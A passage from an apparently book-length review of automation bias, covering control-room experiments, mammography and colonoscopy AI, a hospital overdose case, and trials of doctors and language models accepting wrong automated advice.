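The AutoCAMS experiments provide much stronger evidence that failures affect checking than that checking gradually declines. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, trust rose as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly. Manzey and colleagues also varied the number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one. Among students with no experience of a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. These numbers are too small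 to show that longer experience protects people, but they are no evidence that it does harm.

The researchers point out that a decline might take months or years to develop, but their longest session with the aid lasted two hours. The supervisors at Buncefield had far longer to get used to filling tanks until an alarm sounded. The feedback loop is therefore a plausible explanation of how working habits decay, but there is little laboratory evidence for that part of it.

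The account also leaves out people who read the contradictory evidence, understand it and follow the aid anyway. Only one of the 11 students questioned straight after the mistake clearly did this. The second officer of the Royal Majesty was more like that student than like the others, because he knew that a buoy was missing and still trusted the satellite position.

### How much of the job the aid does

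The 42 students with the aid in the 2012 experiment each used one of three versions, with 14 students per version. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. Researchers call these differences *degrees of automation*. The stages of the job are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

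While the aid was working, the students whose version carried out the repairs kept the oxygen level within limits more of the time than the other two groups and reported the largest drop in workload. All three versions gave the same diagnoses, but these students confirmed them after about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 for the others. Part of the difference came from the hardest faults, where they tended to open the readings but skip the control actions needed to be sure of the diagnosis.

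At the end of the session, the researchers took the aid away and everyone worked by hand for 40 minutes. Diagnosis had not suffered, and students found faults faster than at the start. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves had also become better at keeping the oxygen steady, while those whose aid had made the repairs for them had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this loss weak, but warn that the loss may be greater over years of work than after two hours in a laboratory.

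Six students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also advised them what to do, and five when it made the repair automatically. These differences were not statistically significant, but the groups of 14 were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that suggest the type of aid does matter. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots in a simulator an aid for dealing with ice, which can build up on the wings or on the tail and needs a different response in each case. When the aid was wrong, the pilots performed worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater when it recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in a military command task.

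An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues gave the opposite result. Participants whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when it broke down. But the veto period lasted a fixed time, whereas Manzey's students could finish sooner by confirming quickly. A compulsory wait may therefore encourage checking, although confident users could spend the time on something else.

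Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine operation and, less consistently, had a lower workload. When the automation failed, however, they performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely to appear when the aid went from helping people analyse a situation to choosing what to do.

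The finding suggests that, where failures are dangerous, designers should consider having the aid give a diagnosis but leave the choice of action to the operator. Operators would then work more slowly and less accurately whenever the aid's recommendation would have been right. That may be too great a loss if the aid fails only once in a million uses. This design also would not have helped the six students who followed a wrong diagnosis that came without a recommended action.

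### When skipping a check is sensible

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki questioned the assumption, made in the experiments described so far, that people ought to check more than they do. An operator with ten instruments cannot watch them all at once, and should look most often at those most likely to show something important and only occasionally at those that almost never show a fault. Even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way will miss a fault that appears between glances.

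A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to establish how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word was unfair because it blames the operator when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

The objection weakens the gauge experiments of the 1990s, which recorded the malfunctions people missed but did not measure how often they looked or establish how often they should have. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later calculated an ideal for a flight simulation of this type, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and compared it with results that other researchers had already published. People with a constant, highly reliable program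 divided their attention less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient as the session went on, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. This counts against the idea that people gradually become complacent when a machine is reliable, though they may still have looked too little at the start.

AutoCAMS partly addresses the objection because it records which readings people open, and the researchers worked out in advance which ones are needed to confirm each diagnosis. This standard defines a complete check, but it doesn't show whether making one every time is worth the effort. The students had been told to make complete checks, and they received the same €70 regardless of performance.

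A standard that covers both points compares the cost of a check with the loss it can prevent. The operator should check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong this time, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal it, *L* is the loss that would follow if nobody noticed, and *c* is the cost of checking, including any harm to the operator's other work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an aid's diagnosis is wrong 1 time in 1,000, that a check reveals 9 out of 10 wrong diagnoses, and that acting on a wrong one costs £20,000. Each check then prevents an average loss of £18, so it is worth making if it takes a minute of the operator's time, valued at £1. If the aid were wrong only 1 time in 100,000, the same check would prevent an average loss of 18 pence, and skipping it would be sensible. The break-even point is an error rate of 1 in 18,000. If acting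 on a wrong diagnosis cost £20 million instead, the break-even point would be 1 in 18 million.

The value of *d* is easy to forget. An operator who opens every reading but takes in none of them puts in all the time and effort of the check and learns nothing, which is wasteful as well as dangerous.

The loss also depends on when the next check takes place. If an officer on the Royal Majesty had waited an extra hour to compare the two position receivers in the open ocean, the ship would have drifted another half mile off course without harm. Near the shoals, the same delay could have run the ship aground. An officer who checks every hour throughout the voyage may therefore check too often on the first day and too seldom on the last evening.

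People are less likely to make a check that takes more effort. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models of monitoring in which people are more likely to take in information that is more relevant and easier to reach. The AutoCAMS students fitted this pattern, making 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most laborious. But many operators do the work of checking themselves and bear little of the loss if they miss a fault, so skipping a check may make sense for a tired technician and still be bad for the people living next to the plant.

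### What a flawless record proves

To apply the formula, an operator needs to know how often the aid is wrong, and personal experience is a poor guide. Suppose an aid has been right all 1,000 times someone has used it. If its true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be 0.997^1000, or about 1 in 20. So the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. An aid that is wrong 1 time in 1,000 would produce the same record more than a third of the time.

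In the £20,000 example, 1,000 uses without an error are far too few to justify skipping a check. The operator would need about 54,000 error-free uses to show that the error rate was below the break-even point of 1 in 18,000. One person is unlikely to reach that number, but a manufacturer that collects reports from hundreds of sites might, so operators have good reason to rely on such records more than on their own impressions.

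The calculation also assumes that the operator would have noticed any error. An operator who checks one diagnosis in ten has checked only 100 after 1,000 uses. Even if all 100 were correct, they rule out only error rates above about 3%, unless the operator would have learned of errors in the other 900 some other way. Operators who check less therefore have less evidence about whether it is safe to do so.

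Moray and Inagaki are therefore right that checking rarely can be the best policy, and that nobody should call it complacent without a standard for comparison. But an operator who stops checking because the aid has never been wrong has usually concluded more than that record supports. The formula also gives a reason for caution about training with failures. A trainee who has seen an aid miss 2 faults out of 10 may come to expect far more failures than the real equipment produces, and will then check more than the true error rate justifies. The extra checking may be useful when the possible loss is very large, but it only slows the work when the loss is small.

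### Is "complacency" just another name for the error?

Dekker, who later defended the Amsterdam pilots, and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that words such as "complacency" seem to explain an accident but only rename it. An investigator finds that the crew did not look at the altimeter, calls this complacency, and then gives complacency as the reason they did not look. Writers who try to define the term tend to replace it with something equally vague, such as overconfidence, instead of breaking it into measurable parts, so no evidence could show that the explanation was wrong.

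Much of the published use of the word "complacency" deserves this criticism. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, summarises a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, which found that writers related complacency to boredom, overreliance, contentment, low suspicion, workload and trust, but agreed little on what it was. A widely used scheme for classifying the human causes of accidents lists complacency as a harmful state of mind without defining it. Britain's rail accident investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the accidents and near misses involving track workers that they reviewed. Aerossurance notes that this figure depends on how consistently people applied the label.

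Even careful definitions of complacency can depend on the outcome. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a scale for measuring how prone people are to complacency, finds broad agreement that complacency involves a person monitoring an automated system, doing so less than some standard requires, and failing at the task as a result. If two people check equally little but the aid fails for only one of them, only that person would meet the last condition and count as complacent.

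Innes-Jones proposed asking whether people had failed to see a risk or had seen it and accepted it. In a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015, a track team walked back along a line that was open to trains because they had done so safely earlier in the day. Describing how the team judged the risk gives an employer something to address, which the word "complacent" does not. But that description can also become a label if the only evidence for it is that the team took the risk.

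In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, defending the three concepts in the title, which Dekker and his co-authors had also attacked. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physical signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish it from how well a person performs. On this view, a concept is useful if it helps researchers predict results that they could not predict from performance figures alone.

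The best test for complacency is whether skipped checks come before the error and predict it. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, the aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly. During those faults, students who later followed a wrong diagnosis opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for students who later rejected it. The researchers could therefore have called the first group complacent before the wrong diagnosis appeared, and the students' response to it could have proved them wrong.

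In the 2012 experiment with 56 students, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many readings as those who rejected it. Skipped checks therefore explain some errors of this kind but not others. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism that complacency is only a label applies to accident reports that infer it from the accident alone, but not to experiments that measure the checks directly.

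### Who is more likely to defer

In the AutoCAMS experiments, people with the same training and aid behaved differently, so the researchers concluded that some people are more prone to automation bias than others. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for such a difference between future army officers and the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done an identical experiment in nine countries.

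The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm matched its quality better. The opposite result was also plausible, because officers work under pressure to decide quickly, which might make them rely on a machine. But they also study how military technology fails and expect to use it in combat.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they arrived. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which took about 12 minutes and earned them a tiny amount of course credit. The experiment measured whether people changed their minds after receiving advice and gave them no hidden readings to open, so it does not show whether cadets would keep checking an aid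 through months of routine duty.

### Language models that accept a tool's assurance

The user of an aid may now be another program. Software developers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to look for security flaws in code. They often give the model the output of a *static analyser*, a tool that examines code without running it. The analyser may report, for example, that the code always tests the size of a piece of data before copying it. Such reports can be wrong, but the model also receives the code and can check them against it.

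Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models stop checking other evidence when they have an automated aid. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a known flaw in one version and the repair in the other, and ran 16,572 audits with 11 configurations of models from four companies. Only the analyser's notes varied between conditions. One condition used a false note that the flawed version contained the missing safety check, and another used a false note that the repaired version lacked it.

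False assurances did much more damage than false warnings, lowering the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. In their written answers, the models also disputed false warnings far more often than false assurances. Liu and Gao found the same asymmetry when they repeated the test on seven new models.

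People at NORAD and Three Mile Island had treated an alarm and an assurance just as differently, but the cause may not be the same. Unlike the students, a language model has no second task competing for its attention, and it has no shift to get through. Its training may instead have made it likely to accept what it is given. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, the researchers turned the analyser's facts into a checklist for the model to work through. The model then judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, down from 10, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list.

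Warnings worked no better on the models than they had on people. Telling a model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the improvement did not recur on new code. The researchers got better results by having the model check each of the analyser's notes against the code in a separate request, then showing it which notes it had refuted before asking for a verdict. When the assurances were false, this raised accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs, and it did no harm when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, too little to rule out chance.

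Making the check a separate task prevents the model from skipping it on the way to a verdict, as many of the Berlin students did. It also requires an extra request for every note. By the formula for a worthwhile check, that is a small burden when an undetected flaw could let an attacker into the finished program, provided that the checking model can find the mistake.

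## Medicine: from computer-read mammograms to language models, 2003–2026

When Strigini and colleagues modelled computer-aided breast screening in 2003, they lacked a good estimate of a crucial figure, how often doctors miss a cancer that the program has also missed. A British trial had tested R2 ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), with 50 professional film readers. But the program had missed only about a quarter of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails. To get a better estimate, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues put together a set of films with many more failures for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004).

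The set contained mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. Twenty readers who had taken part in the earlier trial examined the films with the program's marks and decided which women to recall for tests. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without the marks, to see whether the films were hard to read.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
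|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The films were hard to read. Senior readers who looked again, knowing where each cancer was, helped the researchers identify six that were probably invisible on X-ray. Even excluding those six, readers using the program recalled only 33% of the cancers it had not marked, compared with 54% for readers without it.

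Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the program recalled fewer women in every row of the table, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, which was not statistically significant, but the gap on unmarked cancers was much larger, at 25 points.

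The readers' experience in the earlier trial had also led them to expect fewer cancers among the cases the program left unmarked. In each of that trial's sets of 60 cases, the program had left one or two cancers and 6 to 11 normal cases unmarked, so roughly 1 unmarked case in 7 was a cancer. In the new set it was 1 in 3. The researchers did not tell the readers about the change, and four of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before.

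Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or may take the lack of a mark as a sign that something ambiguous is harmless. In the second case the reader is using the program to diagnose, although its makers designed it only to draw attention to things a reader might overlook. The researchers acknowledge that taking some reassurance from an unmarked film is not obviously irrational. In real screening, fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, so an unmarked film is nearly always normal.

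### An average that hid harm to the best readers

The earlier British trial had found that the program made no significant difference to how many cancers readers caught. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial's data and found a small benefit and a larger harm that had largely cancelled out.

Each of the 50 readers had examined 180 cases twice, once with the program and once without, at least a week apart. The researchers used the readings without the program to score each reader's skill and each cancer's difficulty. Skill was the share of cancers a reader recalled minus the share of normal cases wrongly recalled, and difficulty was the share of readers who missed the cancer.

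For the 44 less skilled readers, the program raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it lowered detection of the 15 harder ones by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The gain amounts to about 32 more cancers recalled in about 1,980 readings, and the loss to about 13 fewer in only 90 readings. An average over all readers and cancers shows almost no effect.

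Without the program, the best readers recalled 40% of the hard cancers and the others recalled 29%. A loss of 14.5 points would therefore eliminate the best readers' advantage on the films where a hospital most needs them.

The program correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, so it tended to fail on the same cancers that people did.

The finding about the best readers rests on six people, and the researchers drew the line between the groups after seeing where the effect changed direction. Readers who score highest in one session have usually had some luck, so they tend to do worse in the next, whatever equipment they use. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation because readers' skill scores had no significant correlation with the share of cancers they caught. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because recalling a patient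 whose cancer was hard to detect without the program still improved a reader's skill score.

### Screening with current AI

The software tested in these studies is now outdated. The best evidence on modern systems comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the normal procedure, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI highlighted suspicious areas and sorted examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the rest.

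The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

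If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the woman loses her second reader, and the remaining radiologist may feel reassured and check less carefully. The trial's results include the harm from such cases if the cancer surfaced within two years, and the AI group still did at least as well. The result supports the procedure as a whole but does not show how radiologists treat the cancers that the AI misses.

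The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. In November 2026, England began a larger test due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

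Radiologists can still defer strongly to a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

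Part of each fall is the loss of a helpful hint. Clinics would also soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. Experience protected readers here, whereas in the British trial the program seemed to harm the best readers. The results may be compatible, because Povyakalo and colleagues ranked readers by performance, not years of practice. Their program also failed by leaving cancers unmarked, and a missing mark is easier to overlook than a rating that looks wrong.

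### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the university, reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015) with the help of the people involved.

The boy had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day to prevent infections. Each tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient doctors use to calculate the dose. The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital required doctors to order doses by weight for children under 40 kg. A junior doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 mg.

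No tablet contained 193 mg. Under hospital rules, the pharmacist could not round the dose by that much, so he asked the doctor to reorder it as 160 mg. She typed the right number, "160", while the order form was still set to milligrams per kilogram, which is a form of mode confusion. The computer multiplied 160 by 38.6 and got 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.

The software immediately detected the mistake and displayed an overdose alert, which the doctor dismissed. The pharmacist got an alert too and dismissed it, having seen the "160" he had asked for. According to Wachter, pharmacists at the hospital received alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month, or more than 5,000 alerts a day. Most of them did not matter, and this one looked much like the others. The hospital had also decided against a firm upper limit on doses, because some patients with rare diseases needed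 unusually large ones.

The order then went to a dispensing robot, which packed 38½ tablets. A technician filling the order by hand would have had to count them out, and would probably have wondered why there were so many.

The nurse who received the packets was puzzled, because she had never seen anyone take so many tablets for one dose. She was working away from her usual ward that night. She thought the tablets might be an unusually weak preparation, and she knew that the hospital gave unusual treatments for rare diseases. She considered asking a colleague, but the ward was busy, the dose was due, and she did not want to look foolish. Then she scanned the barcodes on the packets and the patient's wristband. The system indicated that this was the right drug and dose for this patient, and she gave him the tablets.

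Some hours later the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing for a time. He survived.

| Safeguard | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose alert | The order with the normal dose range | Correct, but the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with the dose he had requested | He saw the expected number and missed the unit |
| Dispensing robot | The tablets with the order | An exact match |
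| Barcode scan | The packets and the patient with the order | An exact match |

The scan was good evidence that the robot had packed what the doctor had ordered and that the nurse was at the right bedside. Packing errors and patient mix-ups are common and dangerous, and barcodes are good at catching them. But the nurse doubted the order itself, which the scan did not check. To settle that doubt she needed independent evidence, such as the usual dose in a drug reference or the boy's account of what he took at home. She could also have phoned the pharmacist, who knew that 160 mg was one tablet, and asked about the dose.

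Following the scan was a commission error, because the tablets in her hand were strong evidence against it. The error is forgivable, since she was the last of several people to handle the order, and each check it had apparently passed made it look safer. Nobody had approved 38½ tablets; the doctor and the pharmacist had both approved the number 160, and the machines had carried out the order.

The case also involves both misuse and disuse, the opposite faults that Parasuraman and Riley named. The staff ignored the only device that could detect the error, because it had given so many pointless warnings, and trusted another that could not detect it. Fewer and clearer alerts, or a limit that nobody could dismiss without a second opinion, would have dealt with the problem earlier.

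### Doctors with a language model

A barcode scanner reports only a match or a mismatch, while a language model can give a diagnosis with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that fluent, confident language may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues have run two randomised trials of what doctors do with a model's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, which took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that included practice in critically evaluating a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as their usual reference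 sources. Half of the doctors got the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases.

Under the trial's plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), doctors earned points for three plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top choice and for sensible next steps. The doctors who marked the answers did not know which group each answer came from.

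| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases with good advice. If the errors did no harm on those, the loss on the other three was about twice the average, or roughly 28 points in the reasoning score. The averages also include doctors who never looked at the advice and so could not have been misled by it. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

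Qazi's trial had no group working without AI. Doctors given wrong advice may do worse than those given right advice because the wrong advice misleads them or because they miss the help that right advice would have given. Unlike the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, the trial cannot separate these effects. It therefore measures how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with right advice, not how having the model in the clinic affects their performance.

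The doctors were also working on invented cases, with no patient to examine and nobody at risk. In the altered group, the advice was wrong half of the time, far more often than the model would be on its own. The result is still relevant even though newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The doctors missed plausible mistakes in fluent text, and a better model's mistakes may be just as hard to spot.

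The course on AI did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced the harm, but there was no untrained group for comparison. In the control-room experiments, seeing an aid fail had changed people's behaviour much more than a warning had.

### Colour-coded warnings

The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy with 72 doctors trained in AI. As in the first trial, the doctors saw six written cases with optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and three pieces of advice contained planted errors. Both groups received the flawed advice, but one group also saw two cues when they opened it.

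One cue gave ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other showed a rating of the particular recommendation as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration, as ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces it, the researchers planned to prompt three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in the recommendation, then use the mean. The light would be red if the mean was below ChatGPT's average accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

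Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be trivial or about as large as the loss from planted errors in the 2025 trial. If planted errors lowered scores by as much in this trial, the cues recovered about half of the loss. However, the two trials used different models, and neither measured both the effect of flawed advice and the effect of cues.

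The doctors always saw the average accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped, though the traffic light seems more likely. In the student experiments of the 1990s, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had made no significant difference. Like that word, an average accuracy figure stays the same whether the advice is right or wrong. A light that changes from case to case can help doctors spend their limited time on the advice most likely to be wrong.

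The light's usefulness depends on the information the rating models have. They can detect when a recommendation ignores an abnormal test result or contradicts itself, which a doctor in a hurry may miss. But they read the same description of the patient as the model that gave the advice, so the rating adds no independent evidence about the patient. If someone recorded the wrong drug or left out a symptom, all the models' output will be based on the same mistake. Examining the patient or ordering another test could reveal it, and the rating can help the doctor decide when to do so.

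GPT-5.1 is both the adviser and one of the raters, so the raters are not fully independent of the adviser either. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share misconceptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three raters misses 1 wrong recommendation in 5. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 1 in 125. But if 1 wrong recommendation in 10 comes from a mistake that all the models share, at least 1 in 10 will get past all three, even though each rater still misses only 1 in 5 when tested alone.

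Testing with planted errors makes this problem look smaller than it is. The researchers inserted mistakes that the adviser, GPT-5.1, had not made, so it could flag them without contradicting its own reasoning. In ordinary use, it would be rating a diagnosis it had just proposed. A fairer test would use the model's own errors.

Using the mean can hide disagreement among the raters. If ChatGPT's average accuracy were 80% and two raters gave a recommendation 100% and the third gave it 50%, the mean would be 83% and the light would be orange. The doctor would not see the 50% rating. Since green requires 100% from all three raters, many correct recommendations might also be orange, and doctors who see orange all day may start to ignore it, as the pharmacists in San Francisco ignored their alerts.

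A green light on a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than no light. The planned design kept a standard safety warning on the screen even when the light was green, but doctors can't use a constant warning to judge whether the advice is wrong in a particular case. Six cases in a single session are too few to show whether doctors would keep questioning the advice after months of mostly accurate lights.

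### Pathologists and wrong percentages

Neither of Qazi's trials recorded doctors' answers before they saw the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had participants do the task alone first, so the researchers could count the correct answers they later abandoned.

The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure before testing a tumour's DNA. For direct sequencing, at least 25% of the cells should be tumour cells. Below that, the test may miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI's predictions on the screen. The predictions were the real output of an AI program, very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the others. In each round, half of the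 images came with a ten-second countdown.

The AI improved the estimates on average. Mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the result was different for the decision that matters to the laboratory, which is whether a sample is above or below 25%. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and led the expert to abandon a correct answer in the other 38.

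Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 estimates), within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. In many of the 560 estimates, however, the expert could not have abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI, because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate among the remaining estimates must therefore be higher.

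But some of the experts would have changed their answers even without AI. People's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary a good deal, and someone who answered 24% one day might answer 27% a fortnight later with no help. The experiment had no second round without AI to show how often this happens. Some of the 29 corrections may also have happened without AI.

The experts generally compromised between their own figure and the AI's. In a statistical model of the final estimates, their first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. With weights in that proportion, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI prediction of 40% would settle on about 29% and cross the threshold without accepting the AI's figure.

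Rosbach and colleagues call this shift an anchoring effect, meaning that people's estimates move towards a number they have seen. The shift can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better one, and the researchers cite work that treats giving advice about half the weight as rational. It is a mistake when the adviser is clearly worse, and the experts in this study did move towards the AI even when its prediction was further from the truth than their own, though they moved less in those cases.

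With the countdown, participants increased the weight they gave the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. They abandoned 19 correct answers in each condition, but the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. That difference could be chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protected them from its mistakes but also meant they gained less when it was right.

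### Losing the skill itself

In all of these experiments, the doctors could presumably have done the work without the aid. A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, raised the possibility that using an aid makes doctors worse at working alone. It is the source of the statement in the *International AI Safety Report* that clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours.

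During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas, some of which would later turn into cancer. AI can analyse the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything suspicious. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

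| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. Doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients, compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate.

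This was an observational comparison between two periods, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The two periods also involved different patients, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, other differences may remain. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully whether or not they have used AI.

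The results with AI give another reason for caution. Detection was lower with AI in the second period than without it in the first, although in randomised trials such systems have usually raised detection. Perhaps the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the heavier workload affected every examination. The doctors' own searching may also have deteriorated so much that the AI only partly made up for it. The three percentages are consistent with any of these explanations.

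Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised thousands of times. They may instead have got used to waiting for a box to appear, and so searched less actively on days without the AI. The driver at Southall may have been in a similar position without the warning horn.

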